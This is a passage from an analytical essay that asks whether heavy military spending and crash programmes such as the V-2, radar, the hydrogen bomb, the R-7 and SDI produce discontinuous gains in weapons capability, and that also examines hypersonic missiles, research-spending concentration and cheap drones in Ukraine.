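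Germany launched about 3,000 V-2s, which killed about 5,000 people. Neufeld points out in the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019) that the Allies learned to kill several times as many people in a single night of bombing. All the V-2s together carried about the same weight of explosive as American bombers dropped in two raids like the March 1945 raid on Tokyo. According to Neufeld's *The Myth of the German "Wonder Weapons"*, the missile cost at least ten times as much as the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft that Germany used against the same cities.

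Estimates of the programme's total cost vary widely. A conservative estimate for both V-weapons is two billion Reichsmarks, or about $500 million at the time. That is roughly a quarter of the Manhattan Project's cost, so Ord's statement that the V-2 cost more must rest on a much higher figure. The military history website Weapons and Warfare reports an American wartime survey's estimate that making V-weapons in 1944 and 1945 cost as much as making 24,000 fighters. Germany was then building 36,000 aircraft of all kinds a year.

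Neufeld concludes that the V-2 came too early rather than too late, because it had no nuclear warhead and was barely accurate enough to hit a large city. But it was a breakthrough in rocketry, and he thinks it brought intercontinental missiles forward by as much as a decade.

The American B-29 bomber was more conventional than the atomic bomb and cost more. American Air Museum's *B-29 Superfortress* puts its cost at $3 billion, a billion more than the Manhattan Project. Nuclear Companion's *How much did the Boeing B-29 Superfortress cost?* gives an early estimate of $3.7 billion for 3,943 aircraft. Very little of this was research, since development before the first flight in September 1942 cost only about $9 million. Nearly all the rest paid for factories and aircraft.

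The army was in such a hurry that it ordered more than 1,600 B-29s before one had flown. The new engines kept catching fire, and when the programme fell behind, President Roosevelt complained that "everything seems to go wrong", according to Kirtland Air Force Base. Production then improved steadily, from 157,000 hours of labour for each of the first hundred aircraft to 30,000 by 1944.

By Nuclear Companion's figures, a B-29 could deliver about five times as many tons of bombs a month as a B-17, the older American heavy bomber. Counting distance as well, it delivered ten times as many ton-miles. It cost three times as much, so a dollar spent on B-29s bought a little over three times as many ton-miles. The B-17 had first flown seven years earlier, so ton-miles per dollar doubled about every four years. Bombers had been improving fast throughout the 1930s, and we would need the same figures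 for earlier models to tell whether the B-29 was ahead of the trend.

The B-29 could fly to Japan and back from islands that American forces captured in 1944, which was beyond the B-17's range. This changed the war against Japan within months, although the aircraft was a large improvement on its predecessor rather than a new kind of machine.

### Radar and the proximity fuze

By a common estimate, the United States spent about $3 billion on radar during the war, more than it spent on the atomic bomb. Physicists had known since the 1880s that metal reflects radio waves, the principle behind radar, and at least half a dozen countries had radar projects before the war began.

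The biggest single step in radar cost almost nothing. In February 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot, physicists at the University of Birmingham, built a cavity magnetron, a device that produces powerful radio waves of very short wavelength. Short waves give a sharper picture and need only a small aerial, so the radar set can fit in an aircraft. When British scientists took a magnetron to Washington that autumn, it produced about a thousand times as much power at a wavelength of ten centimetres as the best American device. Soviet and Japanese engineers had built similar devices independently, as one would expect when many people were working in the field. The billions came afterwards and paid for developing the magnetron into dozens of kinds of radar set and making them in large numbers.

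The proximity fuze was a tiny radar in the nose of a shell. It set off the shell when an aircraft was close, so gunners no longer had to guess the flight time and set a timer. Here too the principle was simple, but it was hard to make glass radio valves that could survive the firing of the gun, at about 20,000 times the force of gravity. The United States spent about $1 billion on some 22 million fuzes, and the price of each fell from over $700 in 1942 to $18 in 1945.

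The fuze made anti-aircraft shells several times as effective. Its best-known success was against the V-1 in the summer of 1944. In the first of four weeks, gunners in southern England shot down 24% of the V-1s they engaged, and in the fourth they shot down 79%. The fuze was only part of the reason for the improvement, because at about the same time the guns had moved to the coast and received new radar and electronic computers to aim them. Germany worked on many fuzes of its own but never used one in combat.

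### The hydrogen bomb

President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Nobody knew how to build one. Edward Teller, its main advocate, had a design, but calculations that year indicated it would not ignite. In early 1951 he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam worked out how to get round this problem by using the radiation from an ordinary atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel. The first full test, code-named Mike, followed in November 1952 and released as much energy as 10.4 million tons of TNT.

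That was about 500 times the yield of the Nagasaki bomb, but yields had been rising fast in the meantime. The largest test before Mike, in May 1951, had reached 225,000 tons, so yields had been doubling about every 1.7 years. On that trend the record in November 1952 should have been about 420,000 tons:

size in years = 1.7 × log₂(10,400,000 ÷ 420,000) ≈ 8 years

So the largest single increase in explosive yield since 1945 falls below AI Impacts' ten-year minimum, because yields were already rising so quickly. Energy per kilogram hardly rose. Mike weighed about 74 tonnes with its refrigeration equipment and released around 140,000 times as much energy as its own weight of TNT. For a pure fission bomb that the United States dropped two weeks later, the figure was about 128,000. The large gain in energy per kilogram came in 1954, with hydrogen bombs light enough for an aircraft to carry.

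The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion fuel in August 1953, and in November 1955 it tested one that worked on the same principle as Mike.

### The intercontinental missile

The Soviet R-7 missile flew about 6,000 kilometres in August 1957. The American Atlas did not fly its full range until November 1958. By most estimates the Soviet economy was then less than half the size of the American one, so this is the clearest case among the ten of a poorer country developing a weapon first.

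The Soviet Union needed a long-range missile more than the United States did. American bombers, of which there were many, could reach Soviet cities from bases in Europe and Asia. The Soviet Union had no bases near America, and its bombers would have struggled to get there and back. It approved the R-7 in the spring of 1954. The United States had cancelled an early long-range missile project in 1947 and did not give Atlas the highest national priority until September 1955.

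Warhead design mattered too. Soviet engineers expected their rocket to carry a hydrogen bomb weighing several tons, so they made the R-7 enormous. American engineers learned in 1953 and 1954 that much lighter warheads were coming. This allowed them to make Atlas less than half as heavy as the R-7, but they had to start again with a new design.

The R-7 therefore counts against the idea that the richest spender gets the breakthrough. It is weaker evidence on whether concentrating a budget on one project helps, since Soviet leaders may well have given the missile a larger share of their budget than American leaders gave Atlas. No reliable figure for the R-7's cost exists to settle this.

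The R-7 was also less of a leap than its speed record suggests. It put the speed of weapon delivery across the Atlantic about 500 years ahead of the trend, but only because no earlier missile could cross an ocean. The range of Soviet missiles had been doubling about every two years, from about 270 kilometres for the R-1, a copy of the V-2, in 1948 to 1,200 for the R-5 in 1953. At that rate, range would have reached about 5,000 kilometres by August 1957. The distance the R-7 flew in its test that month was half a year ahead of this range trend, and its design range of 8,000 kilometres was about a year and a half ahead.

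The R-7 was a poor weapon. It took up to 20 hours to prepare for launch, according to the website New Space Economy, and its huge launch sites were impossible to hide from spy planes. The Soviet Union deployed only a handful. The American Atlas entered service at about the same time, in 1959, so the Soviet Union's fifteen-month lead in testing gave it almost no lead in usable missiles.

### Three expensive failures

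From 1946 to 1961 the United States spent about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft that could stay in the air for days without refuelling. Engineers ran jet engines on heat from a reactor on the ground, and flew a working reactor in a bomber to test the shielding, though it did not power the aircraft. They never found a way to make a reactor powerful enough to fly the aircraft, with enough shielding to protect the crew, that was still light enough to lift. By the time President Kennedy cancelled the project in 1961, long-range missiles and mid-air refuelling had removed most of the need for it. The Soviet Union also tried to build a nuclear-powered aircraft and failed.

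The Strategic Defense Initiative, which President Reagan announced in 1983, aimed to protect the United States from a full Soviet missile attack, partly with lasers and other weapons in space. It had cost about $30 billion by the time the Clinton administration ended it in 1993. Tracy recalls in *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* that critics pointed out at the start that many of the planned devices did not exist even in the laboratory. The programme produced useful research on interceptors that destroy a missile by hitting it, but it did not produce the planned missile shield.

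The shield had to be nearly perfect to meet its original goal. The Soviet Union had about 10,000 long-range nuclear warheads in the 1980s. If it had fired them all, a shield that stopped 90% would have let about 1,000 through.

The US Army's Future Combat Systems began in 2003 as a family of armoured vehicles, robots and sensors linked by one network. The army wanted vehicles light enough to fly in a small transport aircraft but as likely to survive as a tank more than three times as heavy. Better information was supposed to make up for thinner armour, since crews would see the enemy first. Government auditors warned from the beginning that most of the critical technologies were immature. The vehicles grew too heavy for the aircraft, and roadside bombs in Iraq showed that crews often did not see the enemy first. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, cancelled the vehicles in 2009 after the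 army had spent about $18 billion. The army kept a few of the sensors and small robots.

### Money, science and thresholds

The table compares the ten programmes. Each share is the programme's cost as a percentage of the country's total military spending over the life of the programme, or over the whole war for wartime projects. Most of these figures are rough. On the same basis, the Manhattan Project's share was about 0.6%.

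| Programme | Cost and share | Was the science settled at the start? | Was there a threshold? | What it delivered | Gain over the earlier trend | When a rival matched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-2 (Germany) | About $500 million with the V-1, or 0.4%; some estimates are far higher | Principle yes; engines and guidance no | Accuracy; not reached | About 3,000 launched | Large compared with guns; poor value compared with bombers | Soviet copy flew in 1948, six years after the V-2, with captured parts and staff |
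| B-29 (US) | $3–3.7 billion, about 1% | Yes | Range to reach Japan; reached | Nearly 4,000 bombers | About three times the B-17's ton-miles per dollar; trend unmeasured | Soviet copy flew in 1947, five years after the B-29 |
| Radar (US) | About $3 billion, 1% | Yes, though the magnetron came in 1940 | A set small enough for aircraft; reached | Dozens of kinds of radar | A thousandfold in short-wave power, before most of the spending | Germany captured a magnetron in 1943 and was using copies in 1944 |
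| Proximity fuze (US) | About $1 billion, 0.3% | Yes | Surviving the shot; reached | 22 million fuzes | Shells several times as effective; trend unmeasured | Not during the war |
| Hydrogen bomb (US) | No separate total; one plant built largely for it cost over $1 billion | No | Igniting the fuel; reached | Working bomb in under three years | About 8 years by yield; almost none by weight | Three years |
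| R-7 (Soviet Union) | Unknown | Mostly | Range to cross an ocean; reached | A handful of missiles | About 500 years by speed; under two by range | Fifteen months |
| Atlas (US) | Several billion dollars, roughly 1% | Mostly | Range to cross an ocean; reached | More than a hundred missiles | None beyond the R-7 | The rival was first |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft (US) | About $1 billion, 0.2% | Reactors yes; light shielding no | A reactor light enough to fly; not reached | No aircraft | None | Never |
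| Strategic Defense Initiative (US) | About $30 billion, 1% | No | Stopping almost every warhead; not reached | Research, but no shield | None | Never |
| Future Combat Systems (US) | About $18 billion, 0.5% | Mostly no | Protection within a weight limit; not reached | A few sensors and robots | None | Never |

Only the R-7 is known to have made a large robust jump, and only on one metric. The B-29 and the proximity fuze might also qualify, but nobody has measured the earlier trends. Crash programmes usually produce less dramatic results than the atomic bomb, and three in ten of these produced almost nothing.

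The amount of money spent does little to distinguish the successful programmes from the failed ones. The known shares all lie between 0.2% and a little over 1%, with successes and failures throughout that range. After inflation, Future Combat Systems spent about as much as the Manhattan Project, and the Strategic Defense Initiative more than twice as much. Future Combat Systems was also highly concentrated by another measure, taking more than a quarter of the army's research and development budget at its peak. However, all the programmes had exceptional funding, so the table can't show what would have happened with ordinary budgets. It suggests only that, among well-funded programmes, more money doesn't make a jump more likely.

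The totals also mix different kinds of spending. The $3 billion spent on the B-29 paid for thousands of aircraft, while nearly all of the Strategic Defense Initiative's money went on research. Comparing research spending alone would make the failures look even worse, because the bomber and the fuze both succeeded with modest research budgets and large factories.

The readiness of the science explains the outcomes better. The B-29, radar, the proximity fuze and the two intercontinental missiles all started from principles that engineers understood, and all worked. The three failures each depended on something that nobody had yet built. The hydrogen bomb is the clear exception, because Truman backed it before anyone had a workable design, and two people found one a year later. The V-2 is a partial exception. In 1936 its engineers had no engine of the right size and no suitable guidance, but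 by the early 1940s they had solved enough of these problems to make the missile fly.

But it is easy to call the science ready after a programme has succeeded. Officials who judge it beforehand can be badly wrong, as Herbert Lin shows in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*. In 1961 the US Army's head of research told Congress that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of Nike Zeus, a planned defence against missiles. In 1966 the secretary of the army said engineers had solved all the major problems of its successor. The army opened one site in North Dakota in 1975 and closed it within months, because it cost too much and would probably have failed against a large attack. Outsiders did better in two of the cases in the table. Critics of the Strategic Defense Initiative and auditors of Future Combat Systems doubted the technology early on.

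Readiness predicts that a programme will deliver something, but not that it will produce a discontinuous gain. The B-29 and Atlas, for example, delivered what engineers expected. A discontinuous gain also requires a threshold that brings a large improvement once crossed, as was the case for the R-7 and the atomic bomb.

Yet nearly every programme in the table, including all three that failed, aimed at some threshold. This is probably because a government has little reason to rush a weapon that would be almost as useful at half the performance. Half a V-2 programme might still have produced a useful smaller rocket, but a nuclear aircraft that is 10% too heavy to fly is useless. The threshold that made the atomic bomb's discontinuous gain possible therefore also explains how a government can spend billions and get almost nothing.

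These three explanations are largely compatible. With more money, engineers reach a threshold sooner, but the state of the science largely determines whether they can cross it. How far capability jumps depends on the technology and the metric, as the hydrogen bomb's yield and weight illustrate. Ten cases can't establish this firmly, but they fit this account better than they fit the view that heavy spending is enough.

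### Hypersonic missiles

Hypersonic missiles are the most recent weapons to attract similar hopes. In practice, the term means missiles that fly above Mach 5, five times the speed of sound, stay within the atmosphere and can manoeuvre for much of the flight. Some glide after a rocket has accelerated them, and others have an engine that keeps running. The name is misleading because most long-range ballistic missiles have also exceeded Mach 5 for decades.

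Russia and China fielded hypersonic weapons before the United States. President Putin unveiled the air-launched Kinzhal in March 2018, and Russia declared the Avangard, a glider with a much longer range, operational at the end of 2019. China paraded its DF-17 in October 2019. The US Army was still preparing its first hypersonic battery for service in late 2025.

Government auditors counted nearly $15 billion in planned American spending on hypersonic development between 2015 and 2024. Russia and China publish no comparable figures, so it is uncertain which country spent the most on these missiles. But Russia's entire military budget in 2018 was less than a tenth of America's at market exchange rates. As with the R-7, the United States was not first, even though it had far more money for weapons in general.

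Being first matters less because the missiles have not lived up to their reputation. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, said that there was "no defense against hypersonic" weapons, and commentators called them game-changing. In a 2026 article, Tracy compared such expectations with what happened when Russia used several new weapons in Ukraine.

Russia first fired the Kinzhal missile in March 2022, at supply depots that older missiles could have hit just as well. On 4 May 2023 a Ukrainian crew shot one down with an American Patriot system, and twelve days later Ukraine stopped a volley of six. The interceptors were a type dating from the late 1990s. Since then Ukraine has reportedly stopped the missile in about a quarter of its attempts. That rate is similar to or better than Patriot's success rate against Iraq's primitive Scud missiles in 1991, according to one critical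 analysis that Tracy cites.

Some analysts reasonably responded that the Kinzhal was not a proper hypersonic missile, because it is adapted from the Iskander, a ground-launched ballistic missile. The Tsirkon, a cruise missile with its own engine, was a better test. Russia claims it can fly at Mach 9 for more than 1,000 kilometres. It probably entered combat in February 2024, and by the end of that year Ukraine had reportedly intercepted slightly more than a third of those Russia had fired. Ukrainian officials explained that the missile slows down in the thick air near the ground, which gives defenders a chance to intercept it.

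These figures come largely from Ukrainian reports, and a government under attack has reasons to exaggerate. The two rates also measure different things, because the Kinzhal rate counts only the missiles that Ukraine tried to stop. In any case, most of the missiles got through, but the record disproves the claim that nobody could stop them. Lin adds that the missiles that landed did not do significantly more damage than ordinary ballistic missiles.

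Heuser, a historian who teaches at the German armed forces' staff college, argued in 2025 that a few interceptions do not prove that the disruption from hypersonic missiles is just hype. Her concern is nuclear war, in which a single warhead that gets through is a catastrophe, however many others the defenders stop. She calculates that a missile like the Avangard, at 15,000 kilometres an hour, could cover 2,500 kilometres in ten minutes, leaving a government almost no time to consult anyone.

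The first point depends on Heuser's doubtful claim that older intercontinental missiles took a few hours to arrive, when the usual figure is about half an hour. AI Impacts estimates that the R-7 averaged about 18,500 kilometres an hour in 1957, which is faster than the speed Heuser gives for the Avangard. The second point is right, but it is equally true of ballistic missiles. A glider flies lower than a ballistic missile, so ground radar may detect it later, and it can turn, which makes its target harder to predict. Those are real advantages, but they add to a danger that governments have faced since the late 1950s.

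Tracy's method avoids some of the selection bias in lists of famous weapons. Lin picked examples of excessive optimism, including an electromagnetic gun that the US Navy cancelled in 2021 after spending about $500 million. Tracy instead studied long-range precision weapons that Russia first used in the war. One was the UMPK, a kit of wings and guidance that turns an ordinary bomb into a glide bomb. Germany had used guided glide bombs in 1943, and few analysts had taken much interest in Russia's. The kits reportedly cost tens of thousands of dollars each, compared with millions for a Kinzhal. Of the four weapons Tracy studied, only the glide bomb did better than expected.

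## Whether the countries that spend most lead in weapons

Crash programmes take only a small part of military budgets. Most of the money pays for salaries, fuel and maintenance, and for gradual improvements to ships, aircraft, missiles and armour. If heavy spending normally produces better weapons, the countries that spend most should have the best ones. That would be evidence that they lead, but not that their technology advanced discontinuously. Researchers do, however, have far more data on which countries lead than on the origin of any single weapon.

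### Who spends the money

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) puts world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion. The United States spent $954 billion, or 33% of the total, while China spent 12% and Russia 6.6%. The top five countries accounted for 58% and the top fifteen for 80%. The American share is close to the 35% that Christiano gave for munitions in the Second World War, and well below the 45% for 1944.

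The American share of world military spending fell by 4.3 percentage points in a single year. Spending rose elsewhere, and Washington approved no new military aid to Ukraine, which SIPRI counts as American spending. The fall is therefore weak evidence about American weapons. The Chinese and Russian figures are estimates, and market exchange rates understate what a budget can buy where wages are low.

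Spending on military research and development is concentrated in even fewer countries. According to a 2005 strategy paper from the UK Ministry of Defence, the United States spent £29 billion in 2003, Britain £2.3 billion and the whole European Union £5.5 billion. Bellais (2009) gives €58.0 billion for the United States in 2006 and €9.7 billion for the European Union, a ratio of six to one.

The gap between American and British spending on military research appears to have widened in more recent figures. JPMorgan put American military research, development and testing at roughly $148 billion in the proposed 2026 budget, according to the blog essay *Defence Innovation Ecosystems*. That is more than Germany's entire military budget. Britain's defence ministry spent £3.1 billion on research and development in 2024/25, according to Wired-Gov's *Research and development (R&D) for UK defence*. The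 two countries may not count the same activities as research, so the exact ratio means little.

Nobody has a reliable world total for military research spending. China, Russia and Israel are among the countries that publish no figures (Hartley 2011, *Defence RD Spending*). *The Effect of Defense R&D Expenditures on Military Capability and Technological Spillover* (Okur 2013), a thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, uses published figures for 34 countries and a rough formula for 48 more. It estimates that the United States accounts for 69% of the world's military research spending and China for 12.5%.

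Economists often measure concentration by squaring each country's share and adding up the squares. The inverse is the number of equal spenders that would be just as concentrated:

equivalent number of equal spenders = 1 ÷ (sum of squared shares)

The answer is about seven for total military spending in 2025 and, by Okur's figures, two for military research. Part of the difference comes from comparing different years, since the United States still made up 43% of total military spending in 2011. But if concentrated spending produces better weapons, the effect should be easiest to see in research.

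### Equipment quality and earlier research

*The Effect of Defence R&D on Military Equipment Quality* (Middleton, Bowns and colleagues, 2006) is the most direct test. It used open sources to score the quality of ten countries' military equipment from 1971 to 2005, and compared the scores with research spending as far back as 1951. It concluded that the countries "got what they paid for". Differences in quality most closely matched research spending from 10 to 25 years earlier.

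The British strategy paper describes what is probably an earlier version of the same work, which covered eleven countries and used a lag of 5 to 30 years. It also reports that returns diminish sharply and that research gives a country a time advantage over equipment that anyone can buy on the open market.

Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of research spending puts a country's equipment three years further ahead. In 2003 the United States spent 12.6 times as much as Britain, which is about 3.7 doublings, so its equipment would eventually be 11 years ahead of Britain's. The first of those doublings would have cost £2.3 billion a year and the last about £14.5 billion. A country can buy a lead this way, but each extra year costs more than the one before.

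The long lag also makes a sudden jump unlikely. If a government permanently doubles its research budget in 2000, and the benefit arrives evenly between 10 and 25 years later, its equipment gains nothing until 2010 and then improves gradually, by a fifteenth of the total gain each year until 2025. The lag also means that American equipment today partly reflects budgets from the early 2000s, while much of the benefit of China's recent increases is still to come.

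The study has weaknesses. It covers only ten countries, and their research budgets change slowly. A country that spent heavily in 1970 probably also did so in 1980, which makes it hard to tell a ten-year lag from a twenty-year one. Rich countries have better civilian industries as well as bigger military budgets, which may partly explain their better weapons. Scores from open sources reflect published specifications, which can be wrong or leave out what matters in combat. An average across many kinds of equipment would also hide a leap in one of them. The British defence ministry sponsored the version of the study in its strategy paper and used the result to argue for more research money.

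Okur's thesis is a later and weaker test. It found that research spending correlated with military capability on four indices, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. The two highest came from indices that Okur had derived partly from military spending, and the research estimates for 48 countries also used military spending, so a close match was almost guaranteed. The United States and China were also so far above other countries that they dominated the result. Without them, the four correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.82. One of Okur's own indices ranked Israel above Britain and Oman above Australia, which suggests that it measured a country's military effort more than its strength.

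Both studies support the more modest claim that countries that spend heavily on research for decades tend to have better equipment, but neither can show that the spending was the cause.

### What extra military money changes

Economists have better causal evidence for other effects of military spending. A factory's costs normally fall as it makes more, but lower prices also attract more orders, so it is hard to tell which causes which. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) avoided this problem by studying American production in the Second World War, when orders depended on battles and hardly at all on price. Orders also rose and then fell, which helped the researchers separate the effect of experience from that of time.

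The estimates come from three combined sets of data. The middle column below shows how much costs fall each time a product's total output to date doubles, calculated from these estimates. The last column shows the share of the average decline that came with time, regardless of the factory's own experience.

| Data | Fall in cost when total output doubles | Share of decline due to time alone |
|---|---|---|
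| Labour hours for ships, aircraft and vehicles (152 series) | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of more than 500 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Prices in army contracts, by type of equipment | 7% | 54% |

At Ford, experience kept reducing the labour needed for each M-20 armoured car even after monthly output, which peaked at 400 in September 1943, dropped sharply. But an earlier study of the B-17 bomber found that productivity at Boeing's Seattle plant stopped growing when production slowed. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappears if each type of equipment is allowed its own trend over time.

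Lafond and colleagues attribute about half of the decline in cost to experience, so large orders do make weapons cheaper. On these estimates, ten times the output would cut the unit cost of a typical product by about 12%, which is a useful saving but not a discontinuous gain. Large orders do not necessarily make weapons better, since the factories mostly built fixed designs. Boeing's Seattle plant, for example, froze the main design after building only 134 of its 6,981 B-17s.

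During the same war, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, an American agency, paid universities and companies to work on radar, the proximity fuze and many other projects. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, traced the inventions it funded and compared the places and fields that received a lot of money with those that received little. The favoured places became centres of invention, with more new high-technology companies and jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. These results measure civilian innovation and employment, and they show a one-off burst of spending producing a lasting change in growth.

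In *The intellectual spoils of war?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025) examined whether government research money replaces private money or attracts more of it. Their data, described in their VoxEU column, cover industries in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, over 23 years, as well as French companies. Because governments may favour industries that are about to grow anyway, the economists used predicted changes in defence research, which depend more on military priorities than on an industry's prospects. They found that a 10% increase in government-financed research led companies to raise their own research spending by 5 to 6%, and that this extra private research raised productivity.

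Government spending also raised private research in the same industry abroad, which partly works against a government trying to stay ahead. Most of the countries in the data were allies, though, so the study does not show how much a rival gains.

Erken, Every and Remmen (2025) estimate in *The economic returns on defense R&D* that 1% more defence research raises a country's productivity by 0.06 to 0.1%, less than other kinds of research do.

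Draca (2013) studied American defence contracts for weapons and other goods from 1966 to 2003. President Reagan's build-up in the 1980s favoured some products over others, so some companies gained much more new business than others for reasons unrelated to their inventiveness. A 10% rise in a company's defence sales increased its patents and its research spending by about 0.7%. Draca notes that defence production is notoriously inefficient, but that military buyers can push companies into more ambitious projects than civilian customers would. The small positive effect suggests that this push slightly outweighed the inefficiency.

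These studies show that military spending can lower production costs and encourage invention. But the effects are modest, and some appear years later in civilian industry. None of the studies measures how well a weapon performs.

### Why a lead can last

The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that copying advanced weapons has become much harder. In a 2019 article on why China had not caught up, they compare two attempts to match a rival's new weapon. The British battleship *Dreadnought*, which made earlier battleships obsolete, entered service in December 1906. Germany had a comparable ship in service by late 1909, despite British secrecy. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed in 2017. Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 inferior even then, although China had the advantages of cyber espionage and open world markets.

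They attribute the difference to complexity. A modern fighter has a vast number of parts that must work together under extreme conditions, and much of what its makers know comes from experience and isn't written down. Stolen drawings are of limited use to a country without the engineers, laboratories and suppliers to turn them into an aircraft. Researchers at SIPRI once used India, an older example, to show how hard it is to develop advanced military technology at home.

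A longer delay does not by itself prove that copying has become harder than inventing, because advanced aircraft also take longer to invent. Britain designed and built *Dreadnought* in about two years, so Germany's three-year delay was longer than the original project. The F-22 took more than twenty years to go from first requirement to service, and China followed twelve years later.

*The Diffusion of Military Technology* (2017) also presents evidence against lasting leads. It finds no difference in how quickly patented military and civilian technologies spread, and government-owned military patents spread as fast as company-owned ones. But patents are public, and they usually leave out the workshop knowledge that Gilli and Gilli consider decisive. The two findings are compatible if rivals can quickly learn a weapon's design but need years to learn how to make it.

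China's progress since 2019 shows that the advantage is not permanent. In 2025 China was testing prototypes of two new combat aircraft, the J-36 and J-50, which SIPRI describes as sixth-generation, one generation beyond the F-22. Prototypes can take a decade to become useful weapons, and some never do. But China, with about a third of America's military budget, is no longer only copying existing American aircraft.

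### Why big spenders miss things

Heavy research spending can make each weapon so expensive that a country can afford very few. Hartley links defence research to rising unit costs and to doubts about whether governments can afford some weapons in the long run. In an extreme case, the US Air Force planned to buy 132 B-2 stealth bombers but received 21, at more than $2 billion each including development.

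Countries that spend heavily also have large commitments. According to SIPRI, the United States allocated $23.8 billion to just two classes of submarine in 2025. The submarines may well be worth the money, since nothing else hides nuclear missiles as effectively, but the shipyards, crews and careers that depend on them make it hard to move that money elsewhere.

Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, built a theory around this problem in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argued that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must change its training, promotions and idea of its main job. The financial cost is lower if the equipment also has a commercial market. Older organisations with a narrow idea of their main job find change hardest.

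In Horowitz's theory, if an innovation costs a lot of money but requires little reorganisation, the big spenders adopt it and extend their lead. If it is cheap but disruptive, their money helps little, and newer or more desperate forces may overtake them. The aircraft carrier was both expensive and disruptive. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but its navy saw carriers mainly as support for battleships, and by 1941 Japan and the United States were using them more effectively. The theory concerns who uses an invention well, so it can't explain who makes it first.

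Smaller spenders also invent things that bigger ones need. The British strategy paper lists Chobham armour, a British invention, as a key factor in the success of American as well as British forces in both Gulf wars.

### Cheap drones in Ukraine

The most common new weapon in the war in Ukraine is the first-person-view drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers by video link into a tank, a trench or a single soldier. It developed from the racing and camera drones that hobbyists had been buying for years. Consumers and mostly Chinese manufacturers had already paid for much of the technology.

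Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million of these drones in 2025 for a little over $2.6 billion, or under $600 each. The total is about 3% of the $84.1 billion that SIPRI estimates Ukraine spent on its military that year. In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that small drones caused 60 to 70% of the damage to Russian equipment. In January 2026, President Zelensky said that Ukrainian drones had made around 820,000 video-confirmed hits in 2025 and accounted for more than 80% of the targets destroyed.

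These numbers should be discounted somewhat. Ukrainian units earn points for confirmed hits and can exchange them for more equipment, so they have a strong incentive to film whatever they strike. Hits also don't always destroy the target. Watling and Reynolds reported that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones never reached their targets, and that most of those that hit armoured vehicles failed to destroy them.

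Even so, the drones are cheap enough to waste. If one in four arrives and one in five of those destroys a tank, it takes an average of twenty drones, costing about $12,000 in total, to destroy a tank that costs millions. This estimate leaves out the cost of pilots, scouts and the artillery that often stops the tank first, but those costs would have to be enormous to change the conclusion.

The United States, the biggest military spender, was slow to follow Ukraine in buying drones in large numbers. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the US Army was buying about 50,000 drones a year, roughly one for every ninety that Ukraine planned to buy, and hoped to acquire a million within two or three years. The comparison makes Ukraine look better than it should, since the United States was not fighting for its survival and needs weapons that can cross the Pacific. But Horowitz's theory predicts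 this pattern for a cheap weapon that requires new units and habits. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in 2024.

However, Ukraine is a poor counterexample to any version of the spending claim. It accounted for only 2.9% of world military spending in 2025, but it spent 40% of its GDP on its military, compared with 3.1% for the United States. Relative to its economy, Ukraine's spending was extremely concentrated. Russia, which spent more than twice as much as Ukraine, also adapted quickly. SIPRI reports that Russia began to buy large numbers of cheaper weapons, especially drones, partly to make up for lost aircraft and armoured vehicles. Russian forces were the first to use large numbers of drones controlled through a long optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot stop.

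Iran's Shahed-136 is a clearer case. This slow, propeller-driven drone flies more than a thousand kilometres to a fixed target and explodes. SIPRI puts Iran's military spending at $7.4 billion in 2025, or 0.3% of the world total and 2.1% of Iran's GDP. Iran would still be a small spender if the true figure were several times higher. Russia began making the Shahed under licence and launched more than 50,000 long-range drones at Ukraine in 2025, including cheap decoys. The United States, with a military budget nearly 130 times Iran's, unveiled its own low-cost drone based on the Shahed in 2025 and sent a squadron to the Middle East that December.

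The Shahed drone's advantage is its price. It added little to what weapons could do, since cruise missiles had flown further and faster with much larger warheads for decades. A Shahed costs $35,000 and carries a 50-kilogram warhead, which works out to about $700 per kilogram. An American Tomahawk cruise missile costs about $2 million and carries 450 kilograms, or roughly $4,400 per kilogram. If defenders shoot down 85% of the drones but only half of the missiles, which are invented but reasonable rates, the cost per kilogram that arrives is about $4,700 for the drone and $8,900 for the missile. The drone's cost advantage then falls from sixfold to less than twofold, although the defenders have also used up expensive interceptors.

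Neither drone shows a clear discontinuity. Nobody has published a long enough series of costs to measure one, and the available evidence points to fast growth over several years. Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones of all kinds in 2024, and planned to buy twice that number of first-person-view drones alone in 2025. As with atomic bombing after 1945, much of the gain came from factories making more of a weapon that already existed, and the largest military budgets were not needed to start that growth.

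### How forces fight

All these comparisons assume that better equipment wins battles. Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, disputed that in *Military Power* (2004). He argued that since about 1918 firepower has been so deadly that survival depends mainly on how forces use the ground. Successful armies spread out, hide, move in small groups under covering fire, and defend in depth with reserves behind the front, a set of methods Biddle called the modern system. He argued that an army that has mastered these methods can survive against much better weapons, while other armies will suffer heavy losses even against older ones.

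In July 1944, the British attacked near Caen in Normandy with more than a thousand tanks, after a heavy air bombardment. The Germans had fewer tanks and almost no air cover, but their defences were several miles deep. The British lost hundreds of tanks and did not break through.

In the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition lost fewer than one soldier in every 3,000. Biddle thought the coalition's weapons technology mattered so much because the Iraqis made serious mistakes, such as digging conspicuous positions and failing to post proper lookouts. When he reran one battle in an army computer simulation and corrected those mistakes, American losses rose sharply. He also found that standard measures of national strength, including military spending, predicted the winners of twentieth-century wars little better than a coin toss. One of these measures was the index that Okur adapted to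 assess military capability.

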